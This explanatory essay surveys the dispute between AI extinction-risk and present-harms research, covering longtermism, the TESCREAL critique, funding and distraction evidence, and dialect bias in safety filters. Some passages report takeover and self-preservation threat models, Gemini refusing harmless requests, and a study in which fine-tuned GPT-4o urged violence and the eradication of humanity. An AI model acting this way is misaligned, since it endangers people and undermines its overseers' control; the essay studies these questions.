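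Two people can also choose the same work for different reasons. One may study biased hiring because she thinks society owes most to its worst-off members. Another may study it because he expects advanced AI to be a century away. If AI improves quickly, he has a reason to switch to other research, but she doesn't.

### Longtermism

The calculation with eight billion people leaves out everyone who might be born later. Suppose humanity could last another million years, with eight billion people alive at a time and each living for 80 years. That makes 100 trillion future people, so a 1% chance of extinction would mean the loss of a trillion expected lives.

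Longtermists argue that future people matter as much as present ones, that there could be a great many of them, and that people today can affect whether they live and how well. The philosopher William MacAskill is the best-known defender of this view. In Prospect, Ethan Zuckerman suggests more humility. He thinks people may help friends and family first partly because they know what those people need, and that nobody knows the needs of people in the year 3000 that well.

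Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, makes a harsher objection. If the goal is a paradise for trillions, Torres asks, "what exactly is off the table for protecting and preserving this end?" The essayist Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that longtermists distrust arguments that would justify atrocities for a tiny reduction in risk, and that their largest funders also pay to help people alive now. This fairly describes their behavior, but Brennan admits that they find it hard to say on what principle they stop, and the arithmetic alone gives them no reason to stop.

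Brennan also argues that ordinary concern about climate change involves caring about people who do not exist yet. That supports only part of longtermism. Pollution makes life worse for people who will be born anyway, whereas extinction prevents people from being born, and many people who think pollution is wrong do not think that preventing births harms anyone. They can still oppose extinction because it would kill eight billion people.

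Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. The philosopher Toby Ord, a longtermist, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in ten for AI and one in a thousand for climate change. Someone who swapped those figures would put climate change first. Brennan is right about probabilities this large, because a 10% risk to people now alive is alarming on almost any moral view. Philosophy matters more when the probability is tiny. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means eight expected deaths among people now alive, which would justify little spending. If the 100 trillion future people count too, the expected loss is 100,000 lives.

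### The eugenics charge

In 2024 Gebru and Torres published a paper that grouped seven beliefs behind the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, and the next three beliefs are closely related to transhumanism. Gebru and Torres argue that all seven descend from the eugenics movement, which tried to "improve" humanity by controlling who had children. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, says that racism, sexism and other eugenicist attitudes "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI".

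Jaiswal (2025) sets out the evidence in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and the same people often belong to several of the seven groups. Members attach great importance to IQ, as eugenicists did, and some have supported Charles Murray, known for his claims about race and intelligence. Some leading figures have made racist statements themselves, including Bostrom, who apologised in January 2023 for a racist email he had written in 1996.

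An argument's origin does not settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression. Bias researchers use both, and Chouldechova used a form of regression to show that criminal records did not fully explain the racial gap in COMPAS scores. Likewise, a machine that maximises a score has an incentive to disable its off switch, regardless of the racial views of the person who first noticed this.

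A claim's origins matter more when people have to rely on somebody's judgement, as they do with the 1% figure. A community with a narrow idea of intelligence may overrate what intelligence alone can achieve. The charge of narrowness is therefore a reason to look closely at what the argument for existential risk assumes intelligence alone can do, though it doesn't show that the assumption is wrong.

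Brennan finds the acronym useful for explaining assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share, but thinks Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. The group includes Yudkowsky, who wants to halt advanced AI, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay will cause deaths. An effective altruist may fear AI and have no interest in transhumanism. The longtermist essay *noticing the skulls longtermism edition* accepts that racial imbalance in the movement is a real problem and treats it as a reason to keep listening to critics, while still aiming to protect the future.

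Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on history. They say in the abstract (reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society) that nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. Engineers can test a hiring program because they know what it is for, but no list of tests can be complete for a system offered for every purpose. Evaluators can still check for particular dangers, such as skill at hacking, but they will miss uses that nobody thought of. Many alignment researchers would agree. Yudkowsky and Torres have both called for a halt to advanced AI, though each strongly rejects the other's reasons.

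### Whose harm counts as a catastrophe?

When Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was asked about present dangers such as surveillance, he said that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that replacement by smarter machines was a more serious threat to humanity than discrimination. Silva and Oduro quote both men as examples of thinking that treats harm to Black people as a lesser category.

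Silva and Oduro draw on the Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treated the well-off white man as standing for all humanity and defined others against him. They trace the distinction between catastrophe and bias to that idea. Slavery and colonialism were catastrophes by any ordinary standard, though humanity survived them.

One reply is that extinction would kill Black people too. Africa has about 1.5 billion inhabitants, so a 1% risk of extinction means about 15 million expected deaths there. This is a good reason to include existential risk among the dangers to Black people, but not to leave out discrimination. Tegmark's remark doesn't justify leaving it out either, because a 1% chance of extinction leaves a 99% chance that the other issues will continue to matter.

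Silva and Oduro's strongest argument concerns the safety frameworks of AI companies. These list dangers that should trigger extra safeguards, chiefly weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most leave out discrimination, though NVIDIA's covers unlawful discrimination on a large scale and Cohere's covers discriminatory results in ordinary use. The frameworks often set the threshold for severe harm far below extinction. OpenAI's 2025 framework set it at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A biased medical system used across a large country could plausibly cause thousands of deaths, so severity alone does not explain why most frameworks leave out discrimination.

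A harm can be severe whether it is sudden or gradual, and a framework could cover both kinds. A company could answer that its framework is for harms that are sudden or impossible to undo, and that it can correct a biased system after release. But the correction would come too late for patients who had already died, and scattered deaths are easier to overlook than an explosion.

### What the experts disagree about

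To find out why AI experts differ, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Of these, 111 (about 10%) took part, and two thirds of those who gave their occupation were academics. They rated nine statements about AI and said how well they knew various technical terms. They also read a short passage, and three of the four groups read one about the dangers of advanced technology.

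Participants' beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own, and tended to think that people could always turn it off and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. The other group saw it as more like an agent, which would develop a drive to preserve itself. This fits Brennan's view that the dispute is largely about facts.

The clusters were not sharply opposed. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are consistent with each other.

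Many participants did not know the arguments. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the term. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", 15% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from considered disagreement.

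That explanation is doubtful. Concern may lead to familiarity, since people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it. The link was also weak, as familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated. Reading a short passage about the dangers barely changed anyone's mind, though that is a weak test.

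The sample is also a problem, because Field's averages for safety researchers are consistent with a group of only seven people. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey, and people interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the share who think AGI is too distant to worry about, 42% in the survey, may well have fallen. The nine statements did not mention bias or disinformation, so the survey cannot show whether people who fear catastrophe care less about either.

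One participant wrote that the top misconception about catastrophe was that it would come from rogue AI and not from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate", such as fake news and rising inequality. Several philosophers and computer scientists have tried to develop a theory of how such harms could add up to a catastrophe.

### Present harms as risk factors

The simplest version uses Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. The standard example is a war between great powers, which could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that existing AI can also be a risk factor.

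In one example, social media companies use AI to choose posts that hold people's attention, which spreads false claims and reduces trust in public bodies. When a dangerous disease arrives, fewer people accept vaccines or stay at home, and more people die. In another, rivalry over AI leads governments and companies to neglect safety tests, which raises the risk from a later, more powerful system. Surveillance could also help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely.

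There is evidence for parts of the first example. In a 2021 experiment by Sahil Loomba and colleagues, false claims about COVID-19 vaccines reduced the share of people who said they would definitely accept one by about six percentage points. No study shows how much such an effect would add to the risk of extinction, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not estimate it. If disinformation raised the chance of an extinction-level pandemic from 1% to 1.1%, that would add eight million expected deaths. But both percentages are guesses, so this argument has the same weakness as the original sum.

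### Accumulation and polycrisis

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who with Gyevnár counted how often safety and ethics papers discuss each other, goes further and distinguishes two kinds of catastrophe. A decisive one is sudden, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative one, smaller harms build up and weaken society until an otherwise manageable shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She illustrates the accumulative kind with an openly speculative account of the world in 2040.

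*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales 2025) develops a similar idea, in which AI causes several kinds of harm, the harms interact to do much more damage than they would separately, and the combined damage destroys humanity's long-term potential. Bales assumes that no single actor starts out dominant, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that nobody builds anything like the paperclip machine. Someone who rejects Bostrom's scenario can therefore still take this one seriously.

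Disinformation and concentrated power show how the second step could work. Suppose that each would do 10 units of damage alone, for a total of 20 if they did not affect each other. But AI may enrich a small group, and people who feel left behind become easier to deceive. A deceived and divided public finds it harder to agree on measures such as breaking up monopolies, so the group gains more power. Its members can pay for private hospitals and guards, which gives them less reason to repair public services. The total damage might then be 40 or 50 units.

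Bales describes three ways this could end in an existential catastrophe. A few people or states could permanently hold nearly all power. People could hand over so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody could take them back. Or a power-seeking AI could take over a society that has become too weak to stop it.

The first step is already happening, and researchers can study the second by checking, for instance, whether places with more disinformation handle emergencies worse. This makes the theory easier to test than a story about superintelligence. Some of the evidence so far counts against it, and Bales accepts that disinformation has probably had little effect on election results. Harms can also counteract each other, as when a dramatic accident leads to regulation that prevents other damage. Bales mentions this but concentrates on interactions that make things worse, because the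 aim is only to show that a catastrophe of this kind is plausible.

The third step is much harder to support, since societies have recovered from wars, plagues and dictatorships. Someone might give the harmful interactions a 50% chance of happening, and then a 2% chance of leading to permanent catastrophe. That gives 1% again, but neither number has been measured. The argument also depends on how "existential" is defined. Swoboda and colleagues found that writers on both sides used "existential" and "catastrophic" loosely, and proposed reserving "existential" for extinction. A permanent dictatorship would then no longer count, which would remove much of Bales's case.

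These theories connect disinformation to existential risk much better than they connect bias. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen list seven kinds of causal link, none of which starts from discrimination, and Bales's list of harms includes inequality but not biased decisions. One could add a link from bias, since people whom automated systems treat unfairly may lose faith in public institutions. But a longtermist who cared only about the size of the risk would have to say that an unfairly treated patient matters more if her anger might destabilise the state, and a bias researcher need not accept that.

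## Whether attention to extinction draws it away from present harms

People who disagree about which harms come first often say that society can deal with all of them at once. Some critics of the extinction warnings reply that it doesn't, because hearings, grants and newspaper space are limited. They think the warnings take time and money that would otherwise go to people AI is already hurting. This is a claim about cause and effect, and its truth doesn't depend on whether the danger of extinction is real.

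### Ten years of the same complaint

In 2016 Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, wrote in the New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* that warnings from Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences. She called this "hand-wringing" a "distraction" from the discrimination in existing systems. She added that the loudest voices in the debate were affluent white men, for whom a superintelligent predator was perhaps the biggest threat. That October, she and the law professor Ryan Calo argued in *Nature* that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use.

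The dispute became much more public in 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a Future of Life Institute letter dated 22 March, called on laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and others signed it, and it had 27,565 signatures by early May. It asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take over all the jobs and perhaps escape human control. Its first note cited both "Stochastic Parrots" and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

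In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for machine-made media. But they accused the signatories of fearmongering and hype, and of addressing none of the harms already under way. They listed the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. "None" was unfair, since the signatories had asked about propaganda. Their argument about who should decide was stronger. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do, and migrants, artists and gig workers to have a say. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

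On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. So did Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose theory of accumulating harms gives present problems a large role. A reply published the next day, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), argued that industry leaders who thought their current or next systems might kill everyone should shut down their data centres. This is a fair challenge to the executives, but a person can want to prevent a danger without thinking it is imminent.

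In June, Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* took the critics' side. It argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

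The philosopher Huw Price, who had signed the pause letter, thought the editors had forgotten a basic rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it (Price, 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). Commercial flying has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and he suggested that rate as a very crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species. This is a good argument for paying attention to extinction, but it doesn't show that doing so draws no attention away from other harms. Price accepts that time and money are finite, but he thinks this is a reason to study both kinds of risk together, since regulators will have to deal with both.

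### What the critics have to show

Counting news stories can't settle whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms. Suppose newspapers run 100 stories about AI a month, 20 of them about bias. After a wave of extinction warnings they run 200, 30 of them about bias. Coverage of bias has risen by half, but its share has fallen from 20% to 15%, so each side can cite a figure in its favor. The effect of the warnings depends on how many stories about bias newspapers would have run without them. If they would have run 40, the warnings reduced coverage of bias by ten stories a month, but if they would have run 25, the warnings increased it by five.

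*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards and colleagues in Noema, explains how discussion of extinction could draw attention away from present harms. People and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a subject that everybody is discussing can push others out. But the subjects it pushes out may have nothing to do with AI, and people who become interested in AI through a frightening headline may go on to read about its other problems.

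Swoboda and colleagues wrote out a more elaborate version of the argument, based on what critics had said in the press. Its first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- Technology executives dominate debates about policy while arguing that they should regulate themselves.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians concentrate on laws for AI that does not exist yet.

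The second premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from present harms. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so Swoboda and colleagues checked whether the premises are true. For each effect, they asked whether it had happened, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the fear of extinction and the growth in generative AI investment, which rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion in 2023. AI executives have a lot of influence over policy, but so do executives in most industries, and tobacco and energy companies used their influence to play risks down. AI companies also worry about present embarrassments. Google switched off an image generator in February 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures.

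This is a strong answer to *Nature*'s editors, whose objections depend on what companies gain. It answers Richards and colleagues less well, because limited attention could make extinction a distraction without any of the four effects. A minister who spends their only hour for AI on extinction has no time left to discuss bias, whether or not a company profits. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some such trade-offs. For instance, removing prejudice from training data might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, but they do not show that it is false.

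They rely heavily on evidence from a late 2023 review by Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance. Grunewald came to think that the argument about distraction was unimportant, because people who agreed about the size of each risk would stop having it. He is partly right, since someone who puts the risk of extinction at practically zero will regard any attention to it as wasted, while someone who puts it at 10% will accept some loss to other causes. But both still have reason to find out how large that loss is, and it may differ for the public, lawmakers, donors and researchers.

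### What the public worries about

The best evidence on public attention comes from three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and the control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

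Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be.

The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, belief that AI could cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points, whereas distraction should have lowered it. The third experiment also found a rise, but it was small enough to be due to chance. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than extinction.

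One result did favour the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had planned to test 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, enough that a few would probably seem to be confirmed by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The effect could still have been real, but in the third and largest experiment the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

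A few headlines therefore seem to do little or nothing to reduce concern about bias. Emma Hoes is more cautious than the paper's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

The caution is justified because the experiments left out much of what critics mean by distraction. Participants had to think about present harms in order to rate them, whereas a distracted person doesn't think about them at all. They could also give every danger the top score, which an editor choosing a front page can't do. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but they tested the distraction claim using the separate ratings. Reading five headlines once is also much less exposure than months of news coverage.

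Freire, Nahon and colleagues add in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) that the experiments do not show how institutions set their agendas, award funding and decide what to regulate. No experiment on individual readers could measure that. A parliamentary committee might drop an inquiry into biased software even though all its members still care about bias.

Repeated surveys would be better evidence about the public's attention. Each month, researchers could ask people to name the AI problem that worries them most, without giving them a list, and see whether fewer named bias or disinformation after a prominent warning about extinction.

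### What lawmakers did

In Scientific American in 2023, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender accused AI companies of publishing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Grunewald reasoned that if regulators were being misdirected in this way, the first big American policy after the 2023 letters should have neglected present harms, but President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini had warned that same month that talk of hypothetical dangers diverts resources and legislators' attention, yet she called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, election interference and workers' rights, although introducing a bill requires little commitment.

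The British government's AI Safety Summit the following month is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers said national governments and existing international talks were better places to deal with bias. Grunewald found this reasonable but still counted the summit as some evidence of crowding out. The two cases may differ because an executive order can grow to cover another subject, while a summit has a fixed number of sessions.

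Swoboda and colleagues add the example of California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. The veto now seems weaker evidence, because he signed a narrower law on those risks a year later. California has laws on both issues, which fits the view that legislators can handle both, at least in a state that passes very many laws.

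Some legislators have also made the critics' argument. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers, including disinformation and child abuse material. The largest setback for Biden's order, President Trump's revocation of it in January 2025, had little to do with extinction.

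None of these examples shows what lawmakers would have done without the warnings about extinction. Records of how they spent their time would help more. A researcher could count the hours committees spent on each subject before and after the spring of 2023, and ask committee staff which planned hearings had been dropped. Legislatures that heard few such warnings could serve as a comparison.

### What people searched for

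Grunewald had no count of news stories, so he used Google searches as a rough measure of attention. Search interest in algorithmic bias was higher after the warnings of spring 2023 than in the months before. Interest in most of the ethics researchers and organisations he checked had also grown or held steady.

ChatGPT could have caused all of this by making people curious about AI in general, so Grunewald controlled for general interest in AI when he estimated the effect of interest in existential risk. For most subjects, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. More interest in existential risk was associated with somewhat more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, and somewhat less interest in copyright.

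He regarded this as weak evidence, since other events could have influenced both kinds of search. The search figures make a large loss of public interest unlikely, but they can't show whether an editor with space for one story about AI chose one about extinction over one about a wrongful arrest.

### Who pays for what

Crawford complained in 2016 that warnings about superintelligence had attracted millions of dollars. The sums are now far larger. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated list of donors, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $409 million in 2025 and will give $1 billion in 2026. Its estimates for all thirteen funders total roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

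Both totals are rough, because they count some money twice when funders give to one another and because Coefficient's billion covers catastrophic risks in general. Forecasts also change quickly. An earlier 2026 version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast $350 million from the adviser Longview Philanthropy, but by November the forecast had fallen to $200 million.

The largest comparable pledge on the present-harms side comes from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a programme that will spend $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year. On these figures, AI safety received nearly six times that annual amount in 2025.

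That ratio does not compare funding for extinction with funding for bias and disinformation. Humanity AI's priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security. Its announcement gives automated decisions about credit as an example under security and does not mention disinformation. Much of the money will go through the foundations' own programmes, so some of it might have gone to similar work anyway. Cummings (2026), in *10 of the Biggest U.S. Foundations Just Pooled $18 Million*, put the coalition's shared fund at just over $18 million in May 2026, of which $8 million had already been awarded. On the other hand, the ratio leaves out what platforms spend on moderating content, which is probably more than all of these donors give.

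Government funding is even harder to compare. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million for research, but that includes contributions from companies and charities, and nobody has published each backer's share. Public funding for fairness research often comes from general science budgets, which don't list it separately.

Even perfect figures would not show that one cause had taken money from the other, because that depends on what the donors would have done instead. Coefficient Giving supports about a dozen causes, including AI safety, and grew partly out of GiveWell, which looks for the charities that save the most lives per dollar. If Coefficient Giving's donors lost interest in AI safety, they might well spend the money on malaria nets, and there is no particular reason to think they would spend it on audits of hiring software.

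Some established funders of work on present harms gave more after the warnings. Grunewald found that in 2021 the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it granted a further $1.33 million over three years, about $443,000 a year. Its support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Two well-known organisations can't represent a whole field, and Ford may have planned its grants before the extinction statement appeared, but the grants are hard to reconcile with a sudden loss of funding.

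Work on extinction risk is most likely to divert resources from work on present harms where one budget pays for both, as at a national science agency or in an AI company's safety department. If grants or jobs in fairness fell there as those in alignment rose, and the total stayed about the same, critics would have good evidence of diversion. Companies rarely publish such figures.

### Where researchers went

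Crawford and Calo's version of the claim, which concerns research, looks premature for 2016. Four years later, ethics papers still far outnumbered safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count. Safety papers have since overtaken ethics papers, but ethics' share of accepted papers did not fall, so the growth in safety's share must have come mostly from other subjects in machine learning.

Ethics might still have grown faster without the competition. A student who might have studied biased medical software in 2019 may have chosen interpretability in 2024, when there were more jobs in it. Conference papers don't record that choice, but the author lists that Roytburg and Miller put online could show how many people moved from ethics to safety, and how many came to safety from elsewhere in machine learning. Interviews with new doctoral students could show what else they had considered studying.

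### The opposite complaint

Some people who fear extinction have the opposite concern, that talk of bias makes their warnings less credible, particularly among conservatives. Companies often use the word "safety" for training a chatbot not to be rude or prejudiced. A politician who regards that training as censorship may then dismiss a warning about loss of control as another call for censorship.

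The Center for AI Safety had a milder version of this worry. In the preamble to its statement, it said that people were discussing a broad range of AI risks, but that it could still be difficult to raise the most severe ones. That is presumably why the statement is short and names no risk from AI except extinction. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, called bias and misinformation important and urgent too, and said that societies could manage several risks at once. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also defended discussing both extinction and present harms.

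The complaint that talk of bias draws attention away from AI safety is weak, because money and research for safety have grown so quickly that it is hard to see what has been held back. It is more plausible that concern about present harms makes warnings about extinction less credible, since opponents of content moderation have attacked it as political censorship. But present failures could also make those warnings easier to believe, because someone who has seen Grok praise Hitler has a concrete reason to doubt that companies can control what they build.

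Responses from the people in Hoes and Gilardi's study who read only about present harms could show whether such stories change people's fear of catastrophe, though the article concentrates on how stories about catastrophe affect concern about present harms. Testing credibility would take a different experiment. Researchers could show liberals and conservatives the same warning about extinction, and tell half of each group that the organisation behind it also campaigns against biased software. If the conservatives who were told this trusted the warning less than the other conservatives did, the complaint would have some support.

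## Where the technical work helps or hurts across concerns

Competition for money and attention would matter less if progress on one concern also helped with the others. Sometimes progress on one has made another worse. Attempts to make AI systems less abusive have made them less fair, and an attempt to make one system fairer made it less truthful. But researchers have found that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it biased, abusive and hostile to human control all at once, which suggests that the three problems are connected inside the model.

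### Harmless tweets marked as offensive

Hate-speech classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, so they also learn the labellers' mistakes. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) traces one such mistake from the labels to the classifier: marking harmless sentences as offensive when they are in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. In that dialect, "I saw his ass yesterday" is a harmless way of saying "I saw him yesterday", but Jigsaw's Perspective tool gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

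For one widely used collection, researchers gathered about 25,000 tweets by searching for terms from a hate speech database, then paid workers to label them. Tweets that software identified as African American English were much more likely to be labelled "offensive", and a classifier trained on these labels associated the dialect itself with offensiveness. It wrongly flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English, compared with 9.0% of those in the English typical of White users.

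The classifier also passed 7.9% of the toxic tweets in White users' English as harmless, compared with 1.1% of those in African American English. COMPAS made the same two kinds of error about defendants. Yet the classifier's overall accuracy was higher for African American English (94.3%) than for White users' English (87.5%), probably because most of the African American English tweets in the collection were labeled "offensive". A company that checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

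The workers' instructions partly explain why they rated tweets in African American English as offensive. Sap and colleagues asked new workers about 1,351 tweets. With no extra information, the workers answered that a tweet in African American English could offend somebody 42.5% of the time. The figure fell to 33.1% when they were told the dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the workers were White, and some may simply have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

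Biased labels can also make a filter worse at catching hate speech. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which people with more racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. A classifier trained on their labels would wrongly remove Black users' posts and leave up abuse aimed at them, so better labels would help with both problems.

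*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that the bias persisted in a popular open classifier, which gave text in African American English toxicity scores averaging 1.8 times those of text in standard American English. How many users this affects depends on the score at which a platform starts removing posts.

### Politer models that lose the dialect

Developers used similar labels to stop language models from generating abuse. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods on a version of GPT-2. One trained the model further on non-toxic comments. Two steered it away from toxic wording during generation, and the last generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

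Xu and colleagues measured the side effects with perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model predicted each word about as well, on average, as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely words. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White users' English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim". GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on White users' English before any treatment, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting of the other steering method.

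Paid workers also noticed a difference when they compared continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect. All four methods reduced toxicity, but the treated models' continuations strayed from the subject more than ordinary GPT-2's did, especially after a prompt in African American English.

The labels were again the cause. Workers had misread the dialect as rude, and words such as "Muslim" appeared unusually often in toxic comments because so much abuse targets minorities. A model steered away from those comments also avoids the dialect and mentions of those minorities. Zo, a chatbot Microsoft released after Tay, would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

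This is racial harm caused by a safety measure, but researchers rarely describe it that way. Silva and Oduro found that only three of 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety.

Developers now rely more on RLHF, in which a reward model predicts which answers people would prefer. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American English than on mainstream White English, and often gave text in the dialect lower scores. This gap is much smaller than the one Sap's team found in false alarms, though the two measures are not directly comparable.

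*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six newer models still tended to favour standard English when continuing a text in African American English. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered this most strongly. Adjusting the models' internal activity towards the dialect as they wrote worked about twice as well as the next best remedy. It also mostly preserved their fluency in standard English, so developers don't have to choose between the two dialects.

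### Gemini's false history

In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew Black and Asian people in Nazi German uniforms and depicted America's founding fathers as people of various races. Google had tuned Gemini to show a variety of people in order to correct a bias in image generators. They learn from pictures on the web, and they tend to draw a White man when someone asks for a doctor or a chief executive.

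Google soon stopped Gemini from making pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior executive, explained that the tuning had not allowed for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become far too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

The bias in these pictures, like the bias in a language model's answers about men and women, shows only across many examples. But Google's correction had to work on individual requests, so Google needed a way to tell whether a request left the person's appearance open. "A doctor" does, but "a German soldier in 1943" mostly doesn't. The same correction that makes pictures of doctors fairer makes pictures of those soldiers false. The false pictures weren't disinformation, because Google did not mean to deceive anyone.

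The conflict between fairness measures in the COMPAS dispute is mathematical, so no improvement in the software can remove it. In the conflicts over dialect and Gemini's pictures, however, labellers who know a dialect, or a generator that recognises a historical request, could reduce one harm without adding to the other. In these cases, the developers had measured the harm they were trying to reduce but paid too little attention to other harms.

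### One bad lesson, many bad habits

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. It suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity. The effect, which the team called emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the requests in the training examples included the explanation that the flawed code was for a security class.

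Training on bad advice can have the same effect as training on flawed code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on wrong answers in any one field made GPT-4o broadly malicious, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

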